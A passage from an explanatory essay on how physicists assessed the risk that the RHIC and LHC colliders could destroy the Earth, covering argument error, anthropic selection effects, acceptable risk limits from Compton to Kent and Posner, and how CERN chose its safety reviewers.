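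They also separated three kinds of mistake. An argument needs an adequate theory, a model that applies the theory adequately to the case, and correct calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo, the error was in the model. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out reactions involving lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the underlying theory was incomplete. He calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million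 years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody yet knew of radioactivity, which keeps the interior warm.

Castle Bravo is the closest parallel to a collider because its designers were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high.

### What this means for the colliders

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument that Dar and colleagues made for RHIC. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there is about a 0.3% chance that the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues wrote that this would easily overshadow the stated bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. But to compare the two, one must first multiply the 0.3% by P(X|not A), the probability of a disaster if the argument is unsound. The product exceeds the bound if P(X|not A) is more than about 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound can stand only if there is some other reason to think that probability is lower.

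Counting steps can make a thorough argument look worse than a careless one, because every added claim lowers the total confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) identifies this problem in a similar method for AI. Some of the 30 steps may be checks that make the argument more reliable.

For the LHC, the three researchers supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the probability of catastrophe, P(X), must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of an unsound safety argument is as low as 1 in 10,000, then the probability of catastrophe given an unsound argument, P(X|not A), must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They concluded that CERN's report should not be the final word and called for further work by a group with expertise beyond theoretical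 physics.

The limit of 1,000 was only an illustration, and the paper gives no overall probability for the LHC. Ord put the risk of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 in a correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a magazine report on a July 2008 conference in Oxford. If the chance of an unsound argument is 1 in 1,000, this range implies a P(X|not A) of 0.1% to 10%. The upper end is very high for a chain of events as speculative as those in the previous section.

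Ord had explained his distrust of the physics in an earlier blog post, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. Physicists know that their theories are incomplete where gravity and quantum mechanics both matter, as they do for micro black holes. This is a good reason to doubt a calculation that relies on Hawking radiation. It is a weaker reason to doubt the cosmic-ray argument, because natural collisions obey the true laws of physics, whatever those are, although comparing them with artificial collisions still requires some theory.

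### The observation selection effect

Ord and colleagues cited the observation selection effect as an actual flaw in a collider safety argument. People will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, because only survivors can look back. The hardest case is the vacuum bubble, which travels at the speed of light, so astronomers could not see one destroy a distant galaxy before it reached them too.

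Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence without this bias. For black holes and strangelets, they pointed to the other planets and to stars more than ten billion years old, whose destruction would not necessarily have killed us. For the vacuum bubble, they used the date of the Earth's formation:

- Suppose bubbles destroy any given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region lasts until time t after the Big Bang is then e^(−t/τ).
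- If τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early.
- The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late according to a model of when habitable planets formed.
- If τ were less than 1.1 billion years, an observer would have less than a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed so late.

They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's estimate that nature produces dangerous events at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, which gave an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year for accelerators.

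The calculation assumes that catastrophes occur at a constant rate, that the model of planet formation is roughly right, and that cosmic rays and matter are spread fairly evenly through space. Tegmark and Bostrom expected errors in these assumptions to change the result only modestly. The limit does not cover dangers that only technology can create.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, called the reasoning fundamentally mistaken. An asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists, so a planet that formed late has faced no more danger than an older one had at the same age. We therefore can't infer from its date of formation how common asteroids are. The date is informative only if a catastrophe would also stop later planets from forming. A vacuum bubble would do that, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, in which they thank Kent for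 spotting loopholes, relies on the date only for that case.

Kent's objection to the last step is harder to answer. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, nature produces dangerous events only ten times as often as the collider. The limit would then be a hundred times weaker, at 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

Others deny that there was any bias to correct. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) had claimed that historical records systematically understate how often catastrophes that could kill the observers occur. In its example, a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending human life. People who survived many periods would typically find eruptions in only one period in 11, so their record would understate the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

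Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that the survivors do not know the true rate. If it were one half, they would almost certainly be dead, so their long survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. This evidence cancels the survivorship bias, making the record a fair guide. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. She could reasonably infer from the Earth's survival that its dangers are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence, so they should infer the same. The argument depends on how to reason about chances that affect how many observers exist, which philosophers still dispute.

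For the vacuum bubble, it makes little difference whose limit is right. Tegmark and Bostrom calculate, at 95% confidence, that natural catastrophes happen at most once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a limit of once every 4.5 billion years from the fact that the universe around us has lasted 13.7 billion years. Even Tegmark and Bostrom's more cautious limit of once every billion years would allow only about 14 catastrophes since the Big Bang, which would raise the earlier bound for RHIC from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to about 3 × 10⁻³⁵.

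The episode illustrates argument error, though not quite as Ord and colleagues intended, because at least one of the arguments about it must be wrong. They wrote that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety report before Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap and fixed it. Before Ord and colleagues wrote this, Kent had argued that the fix was faulty, and Thomas now argues that there was no gap.

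### Do independent arguments multiply down the error?

A second argument can reduce the chance of error. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and their failures are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano layer their arguments in this way, relying on the evidence from dense stars only if black holes neither decay nor keep their charge.

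But few arguments about the same machine are fully independent. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that the astronomical bounds for RHIC also rely on theoretical assumptions. If physicists are wrong about how strangelets behave, both the theoretical and astronomical arguments may fail.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled this problem for safety-critical software. One argument relied on testing the program, and the other on a proof that it met its specification. Mistakes in the specification could mislead both. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. A reduction of that size would turn a 1 in 1,000 chance of error into 1 in 3,000, far from the one in a million that two independent arguments with that error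 rate would give. In some versions of the model, an entirely favourable second argument even lowered confidence. This could happen when a result looks too good, since a test that finds no faults may be broken. Littlewood and Wright did not claim that real experts run into this.

Engineers face the same difficulty with backup equipment, since one flood can disable three pumps at once. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), therefore limits how much reliability a plant can claim from duplicate parts. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), a plant should generally not claim that such shared failures happen less than once per 100,000 times the system is needed. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or even one in 1,000. These figures are judgements about equipment, but the same reasoning applies to safety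 arguments. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the arguments for a collider's safety share a flaw, adding another argument with the same flaw cannot reduce the chance of error below that.

Dependence between the arguments can also favour safety. If the quantum principles behind the decay of black holes are wrong, the holes would probably also keep their charge, and the Earth's survival would then be evidence of safety. A reviewer therefore has to work out what would make all the arguments fail together, rather than just count them.

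### Where could P(X|not A) come from?

The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. Error rates don't help because they measure only how often mistakes occur, and the consequences of mistakes vary widely. Kelvin's wrong estimate of the Earth's age endangered nobody, but underestimating the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test led to a man's death.

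Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, suggests a practical source. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger on a new model who knows nothing else about it faces a risk of up to about

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Suppose the manufacturer can also show that the risk would be at most 10⁻⁴ even if its main argument failed. Strigini calls this a backup claim. It reduces the total risk to about 10⁻⁵, a hundredfold improvement, without making the main argument any more reliable.

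The LHC case could support backup claims, although nobody has quantified them. If the white-dwarf argument is wrong, a disaster still requires extra dimensions of a suitable size and a black hole that is stable, neutral, slow enough to stay in the Earth and quick to grow. Someone who finds each condition unlikely can defend a P(X|not A) far below 0.15%. But the same consideration must not count twice. If A already includes the expectation that black holes decay, that expectation cannot also lower P(X|not A).

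### Would the method condemn every new experiment?

At the Oxford conference, Michelangelo Mangano of CERN objected to Ord: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." According to Reason, Ord answered that his analysis applies only to experiments that threaten human survival. The reporter asked whether Ord could think of another such case, and he reluctantly said no.

Philosophers call a more general form of the objection Pascal's mugging. If a large enough harm outweighs any small probability, anyone can block a project by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises the objection but sets it aside for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That answer doesn't work for the LHC, where the probabilities in question are tiny.

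Ord and colleagues considered dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it would, and holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The risks of running the LHC and leaving it switched off don't cancel out in this way, because physicists had published theories in which the LHC would make black holes, and nobody had described how leaving it off would destroy the Earth.

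This reply protects ordinary activities but leaves a problem for experiments with a barely plausible route to disaster. Critics can invent such routes faster than physicists can refute them, and each refutation could itself be wrong. The method would be unworkable if every new scenario started with a P(X|not A) of 1%. Reviewers can avoid this by asking how much established physics would have to be wrong for the scenario to happen, and setting the figure accordingly. This still requires judgement, but others can examine how the figure was reached.

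The method also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In the example of one in a billion, the probability of disaster would still be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is a hundred times the report's figure. Even a reader who strongly doubts the method therefore has reason to raise the estimate.

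### Signs that a stated probability is too small

A reviewer can often tell that a figure is smaller than its argument can support, without knowing the true risk. The basic check is to multiply a realistic chance of error by a defensible P(X|not A). If the product is larger than the stated probability, the stated probability understates the risk. Several other signs are visible in the report itself:

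- It gives a tiny figure, or calls the disaster impossible, without discussing its own chance of error or what would happen if its main argument failed.
- The figure changes enormously with one disputed assumption. The Moon's survival limited the risk from RHIC to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on one reading of the evidence and gave no limit at all on another.
- Nobody outside the original team has repeated the calculation, or arguments that look independent share the same data or theory.
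- The numbers change after criticism while the conclusion stays the same. As *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts, the first draft of the Brookhaven report gave bounds ten times weaker than the revised one, and described limits of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ as "a comfortable margin of error". The physicists dropped that description after Kent objected, but still saw no reason to delay the collider.

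## Deciding how small a risk is small enough

Even if everyone agreed on the probability that a collider would destroy the Earth, with a fair allowance for mistakes, they would still need to set an acceptable risk limit, the probability of disaster above which the project should not proceed. Physicists seem to have first faced this choice during the Second World War, when some wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

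### Compton's three in a million

At a meeting of physicists on bomb designs in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat more air and spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men saw a need for further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

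The novelist Pearl Buck reported a numerical limit for acceptable risk in a 1959 magazine article about a conversation with Compton. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes her account. Compton told her he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporize the Earth. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at his limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

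Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and made the first calculations, denied that such a figure had ever existed. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976. In a 1991 interview, reported in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said Compton had never seen the calculations.

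The physics largely supports Bethe. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, compared the energy released by nitrogen fusion with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. The losses were always larger, even when they assumed nitrogen fused very easily. At the most dangerous temperature, tens of billions of degrees, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb they considered could make the air that hot. They gave no probability of disaster, but they conceded that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work.

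Bethe had been less categorical at first. Soon after the war, Time reported that he had told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken". Before the first bomb test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke conclude that physicists could not yet have ruled ignition out. Measurements at an Oak Ridge accelerator in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Later, the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion with greatly exaggerated reaction rates, and the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, called ignition "completely impossible".

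Adrian Kent, the Cambridge physicist who criticized the Brookhaven report, examined the episode in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. When he contacted Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent agreed that no meaningful calculation could have produced it. But Compton never corrected Buck's article, which portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. Kent inferred from this that Compton did give the figure and considered three in a million roughly the highest risk the war effort could justify.

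Compton's silence is weak evidence. He died three years after the article appeared, and his remark about the Nazis suggests that he would have accepted no risk. Even so, the figure has become a reference point. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark gave the name "Compton constant" to the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI, which he wants AI companies to calculate. People often misquote the original figure. Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) corrects a newspaper that gave it as one in three million, which would be nine times stricter, and Horgan makes the same mistake.

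### Kent's critique of the collider bounds

Kent, writing mainly about RHIC, asked whether the bounds from natural collisions would be reassuring enough if one had nothing else to rely on. He proposed imagining that the true probability of disaster is as high as the bound allows. Anyone who would refuse to run the collider in that case needs more evidence of safety than the bound provides. Kent did not argue that the collider was dangerous, and he thought the true risk was exactly zero if current theory is right.

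Dar and colleagues had limited the probability of a strangelet disaster to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten-year life. The world's population was then about six billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

By the same calculation, one of the weaker bounds from the Moon's survival, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorized RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through a radiation leak. He guessed that most people's limit would be below about ten such deaths. Calling the risk negligible would require expected deaths well below one, and so a probability of catastrophe well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

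Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply it by the world's population. His reaction has some merit, since a chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which few people worry about. But a collider disaster would kill everyone at once. Kent appealed to risk aversion, the ordinary preference for a certain loss over a gamble with the same average loss, which is why people buy insurance. A risk-averse society should regard a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people as at least as bad as the certain deaths of 120.

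The Brookhaven physicists, Jaffe and colleagues, had applied a much looser standard in their first version. They wrote that the limit from supernovae was "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". The limit was 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, so the value required for safety must have been about 10⁻¹¹. Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, that would mean about two dangerous strangelets. Kent pointed out that a machine that only just met this standard would probably destroy the Earth, though he suspected the physicists had been confused rather than reckless.

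The revised version drops this standard and no longer calls any of the lunar bounds comfortable. Kent accepted that the revision corrected the science, but he did not think it was a sufficient public correction. As he understood it, the US government had approved RHIC based on the first version, and nobody had sought approval again. In October 2002, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

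### From nuclear waste to one in a quadrillion

Kent then looked for a limit that society had already adopted for another danger. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had rules for sites that store solid nuclear waste. The yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed must never exceed 10⁻⁵, and operators must keep reducing it until it falls below 10⁻⁶. Kent took the second figure as the standard and scaled it up:

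- An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent assumed about five.
- A 10⁻⁶ chance of killing five people amounts to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
- For a disaster that kills six billion people, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹), or about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

That is one in a quadrillion. Kent wanted the probability to be well below even this, because of risk aversion.

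He also argued for counting people who have not been born. The Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, the number of future lives is

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷

This is ten million times the number alive at any one time, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. Kent called the calculation crude and the conclusion controversial. It is unclear, for instance, who suffers the loss if future people never exist. He asked readers whether it would be far worse for a disaster to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so readers who say yes must put a high value on future lives, while the rest have little reason to accept the stricter limit.

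Extending the board's rule from waste sites to the whole planet is disputable. The rule limits the risk to each exposed person, and a collider with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would expose each of us to the same risk as people living near a waste site. The rule would therefore allow a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, and the bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is 500 times smaller. Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year is a billion times stricter than 10⁻⁶ because he compared total deaths. His comparison is reasonable if killing more people makes a disaster worse, as nearly everyone believes, but his limit depends on that principle as well as the board's policy.

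### Costs, benefits and asteroids

A limit based only on deaths ignores what the risk would buy. Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge known for applying economics to law, included the benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he regarded as conservative. For illustration, he supposed that RHIC had a one in ten million chance of causing it each year:

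$600 trillion / 10,000,000 = $60 million a year

On this approach, that sum is a cost of running the collider, like staff and electricity, and the project is worthwhile if its benefits exceed the total cost.

The method usefully allows a larger risk for a larger benefit, so a wartime weapons project and a physics experiment need not have the same limit. But its answer depends on prices that nobody can observe. The $600 trillion in Posner's example comes to $100,000 for each of six billion people, while American regulators at the time valued a life at around $6 million when they assessed safety rules. Using their value would raise the yearly cost in the example from $60 million to $3.6 billion. The value of knowing more about quarks is at least as hard to estimate.

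Kent conceded that some cost-benefit analyses might justify a looser limit than his. But those analyses would support the claim that a real risk was worth taking for the sake of the physics, whereas the laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible.

Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven suggested comparing the risk with natural dangers instead. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so Kent put the risk of extinction from such impacts at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this or, in a stricter version, much smaller.

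Kent found that many thoughtful people accept this test and many others consider it irrational. He sided with the critics, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many die naturally. Asteroids may not be an unavoidable background danger, since people can look for them and perhaps deflect them. The test also doesn't account for cumulative risk, so a hundred projects could each pass it and together pose many times the natural risk.

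An example using RHIC's risk bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year and a population of six billion shows how far these methods diverge. If the collider's benefits exceed its ordinary costs by $100 million a year, an invented figure, cost-benefit analysis allows a yearly probability of extinction of up to $100 million divided by the cost of extinction.

| Method | Highest acceptable probability per year | Would RHIC's bound pass? |
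|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit, extinction costs $600 trillion | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes, by a factor of about 80 |
| Cost-benefit, $6 million per life | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | Only just |
| Asteroid test, using 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | No, too high by a factor of 2 |
| At most one expected death in ten years | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | No, by a factor of 120 |
| Kent's limit, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ | No, by a factor of 2 million |
| Cost-benefit, $6 million per life, future lives included | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | No, by a factor of 7 million |
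| Kent's limit, future lives included | 10⁻²² | No, by a factor of 20 trillion |

The most lenient limit is more than a hundred million times higher than Kent's limit for present lives. Most of the spread comes from whether a method weighs the risk against benefits and whether it counts future people. Better physics cannot settle either choice, but it could lower the bound on the risk, and a low enough bound would pass under any method. The bound for the vacuum bubble, 2 × 10⁻³⁶, is well below all seven limits in the table.

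### Excluding a disaster without a number

Jaffe and colleagues preferred to avoid a numerical limit and relied on physical arguments that, in their view, exclude a disaster "beyond any reasonable level of concern". Bethe took the same approach to the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. German courts later applied a similar standard, practical exclusion, in the case against the LHC.

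This approach suits some dangers better than any number would. Once physicists had measured how nitrogen fuses and found that the air would always cool faster than it burned, it made little sense to ask whether the chance of ignition was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²². Any figure would have been invented, as Compton's probably was. Demanding a figure can even make a sound argument look doubtful, because people who see a small number ask why it isn't zero.

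The weakness is that each expert decides privately how much doubt is reasonable. When a physicist calls a disaster excluded, an outsider can't tell whether that means one chance in a million or one in a quadrillion, a billion times smaller. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson thought the bounds for RHIC were adequate, but still wrote in *Nature*, "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough." The comparison with the atmosphere is also limited, because physicists could measure nitrogen fusion in a laboratory, but nobody could measure how a negative strangelet behaves without first making one.

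### Would a strict limit forbid almost everything?

Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough loss outweighs any small probability, is a problem for strict limits too. A society that applied Kent's limits consistently might have to give up much more than colliders. Kent himself reported this objection from critics, who called such limits "impossibly Utopian" and feared that progress would stop.

The objection is stronger once we allow for the chance that a safety argument is unsound. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year allows a total risk of 10⁻¹⁴ over ten years. Suppose a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. The limit could then be met only if the probability of disaster given an unsound argument were below 10⁻¹¹, or below 10⁻¹⁸ with future lives included. Few people could defend such figures for anything they did not already consider impossible.

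Kent replied that regulators already work with limits of one in a million for accidents that would kill a handful of people, and he saw no reason why careful research could not establish bounds many orders of magnitude lower for a global disaster. For RHIC, he suggested more theoretical work and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments. If scientists still could not establish an adequate bound, he thought they should postpone or abandon the experiment. He added that the policy could be revised if it proved unworkable, but that it was too early to assume it would be, since nobody had identified which activities it would block.

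Later events partly support him. By 2008 physicists had much better evidence against strangelets than in 1999, but a good deal of it came from running RHIC, the experiment whose safety had been in question. A strict rule against starting RHIC would have delayed this evidence, which later made the LHC look safer, though lower-energy runs might have supplied some of it.

One could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible, since that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men do not worry about it. That threshold is far too high for a risk to the whole planet, where a probability just below it amounts to almost 600,000 expected deaths.

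A lower threshold avoids that result but leaves a deeper problem, because the answer depends on how the risk is divided. Dar and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 10⁻¹⁹ on the probability of disaster per collision. Someone who ignored every risk below 10⁻¹² could dismiss each collision in turn and never consider the total of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the whole programme. A sensible rule would have to apply to the project as a whole, or even to all similar projects together, and the rule itself provides no basis for deciding how many to include.

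In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every way of weighing tiny chances of enormous outcomes has uncomfortable results. They imagine a series of gambles, each with a slightly smaller chance of winning a vastly larger prize than the one before. Someone who accepts every trade gives up a near-certain good for almost no chance of an enormous one. Someone who refuses at some point turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to deny that if one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Uncomfortable results are therefore not enough to discredit the use of expected deaths, since the alternatives have them too.

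Another objection is that people do not simply try to live as long as possible. They climb mountains and drive fast, and humanity might reasonably accept a small risk for the sake of discovery. Kent called this arguable, but replied that policymakers count lives because more people share that value, and hold it more strongly, than any competing value. The risks also differ in consent, because a climber chooses the danger, whereas nearly everyone a collider disaster would kill had no say in building the machine.

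### Agreeing on the limit in advance

Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before a particular experiment came up, though he did not expect everyone to settle on one number. He also wanted them to investigate well in advance whether the experiment could meet those limits. He thought experts with no stake in the experiment should conduct the debate.

The Brookhaven report shows why it matters whether a limit on acceptable risk is set before the risk is calculated. The physicists who wrote it calculated bounds on the risk and then judged them with no earlier standard for comparison. The lunar bounds changed tenfold between versions of the report, but the verdict on RHIC stayed the same. If a limit had been set beforehand, the physicists would have had to say whether each bound met it.

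Independence is harder to arrange, because the people who understand heavy-ion collisions best are mostly those who want to study them. Kent himself acknowledged financial support from CERN in his paper. But choosing a limit on acceptable risk takes less knowledge of particle physics than calculating an upper bound on the actual risk. It requires judgements about deaths, benefits and future generations, on which physicists have no special authority. Kent thought that policy should ultimately follow the majority's view, but he admitted that nobody yet knew what the majority thought about future lives.

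If Buck's account is accurate, Compton set his limit before he had the result. But he was a leader of the project he was judging, and wartime secrecy kept outside scientists from checking the calculations. The public first read about his limit of three in a million in 1959, fourteen years after the test.

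## Choosing the reviewers and taking the decision at CERN

Kent had proposed agreeing on a risk limit in advance with experts who had no stake in the experiment, but CERN did not do this. Three groups of physicists examined the LHC's safety before it started, as a similar committee had done for RHIC. None of them named a probability of disaster above which the LHC should not run, and neither did the CERN Council, which had the power to stop it.

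### Four groups of physicists

| Group | Who asked for the review | Members | Ties to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven committee, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | 4 | All from universities, but some planned to do experiments at RHIC |
| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | CERN's management | 6 | One worked at CERN |
| LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008 | CERN's management | 5 | At least four worked at CERN |
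| Panel of the Scientific Policy Committee, 2008 | The President of the CERN Council | 5 | All sat on the committee that advises the Council |

Brookhaven's director chose Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek. Wilczek had already answered the safety question in *Scientific American*. Johnson counts three of the four as experimenters who planned to work at RHIC and later did, but at most two could have been, since Jaffe and Wilczek are theorists. The committee was free to recommend a delay, but this would have been awkward for Brookhaven. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay could have helped CERN, a competitor. One member called the safety question "absurd" and suggested that the laboratory needed the report to protect its reputation. A physicist with that attitude may still get the answer right, but has little reason to look hard for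 flaws in the argument.

CERN's first review group, which CERN called independent, had the most members from outside the laboratory. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) gives a CERN address only for Peter Sonderegger and lists the other members at addresses in Saclay, Paris, Aarhus, Oxford and Heidelberg.

In 2007, questions from the press and the public led CERN's management to set up another group. Four of its five members, John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked in CERN's theory division. The revised report gives a Moscow address for the fifth, Igor Tkachev, but Johnson found that the first version had placed him at CERN too. According to Johnson, CERN never presented this group as independent.

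CERN's management asked the group to review the arguments of 2003 and update them with results from RHIC and newer theory. According to Ellis and colleagues, the group was not asked to advise on whether to start the collider. It could have reported a danger, but only the management or the Council could have acted on the report.

For black holes, the group relied on the white-dwarf argument by Giddings and Mangano, so Mangano was helping to assess his own work. Giddings was at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and CERN had granted him a visiting position in 2006, which he took up in 2009. The two men gave their paper to the group before showing it to other physicists or the public.

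The Scientific Policy Committee then examined both documents. The Council had set up the committee in 1954, under CERN's founding convention, to advise on research priorities. The Council's president asked for an "independent opinion", and the committee formed a panel of five: the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, Fabio Zwirner, Bryan Webber, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza and Peter Braun-Munzinger. The panel endorsed the safety report, and all 20 members of the committee agreed.

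CERN described the 20 as "independent external scientists". They were external in that they advised CERN from outside, but the Council controlled their terms of office. In the same week, it extended Cavalli-Sforza's and Webber's terms by six months, a routine change to bring all the members onto the same calendar. Still, the Council was getting its second opinion from its own standing advisers, whose main job was to help plan CERN's research.

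The panel could have withheld its endorsement or asked for more work. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* notes that the white-dwarf argument would need further work before it could cover much more powerful colliders, but it expresses no doubt about the LHC.

Johnson noticed that the language grew more certain at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance". Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the committee wrote that the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger from them. Yet all three statements rested mainly on Giddings and Mangano's paper. A delegate who read only the committee's statement would not have learned that Giddings and Mangano had been more careful.

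In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that there had been no scientific motivation for the safety reviews. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that he called them a "foregone conclusion". He may have meant only that the physics was already clear. But a review by someone who is sure of the answer before starting mainly explains that answer, and an authorizing body should not count it as a separate test.

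### The Council and its votes

Twelve European states founded CERN under a 1953 convention that puts the Council in charge. The Council appoints the director-general, who manages the laboratory. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert 2008), a paper for the German parliament, explains how the Council votes. Each member state has one vote and sends two delegates, one for the government, which pays, and one for the country's scientists. A simple majority is usually enough, though the Council tries to reach consensus. Germany had one vote like every other member, though it paid about a fifth of the budget.

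The United States, Russia, Japan, India, Israel, Turkey, UNESCO and the European Commission were observers, who could follow the Council's business but not vote. The 20 member states in 2008 had about 7% of the world's population, so more than 90% of the people a disaster would have killed had no government with a vote.

The Council approved the LHC on 16 December 1994, long before the dispute (Arvidsson 2023, *Safeguarding the Far Future*). Theorists first showed in 2001 that the collider might make black holes, so the delegates cannot have weighed and accepted that danger when they approved it.

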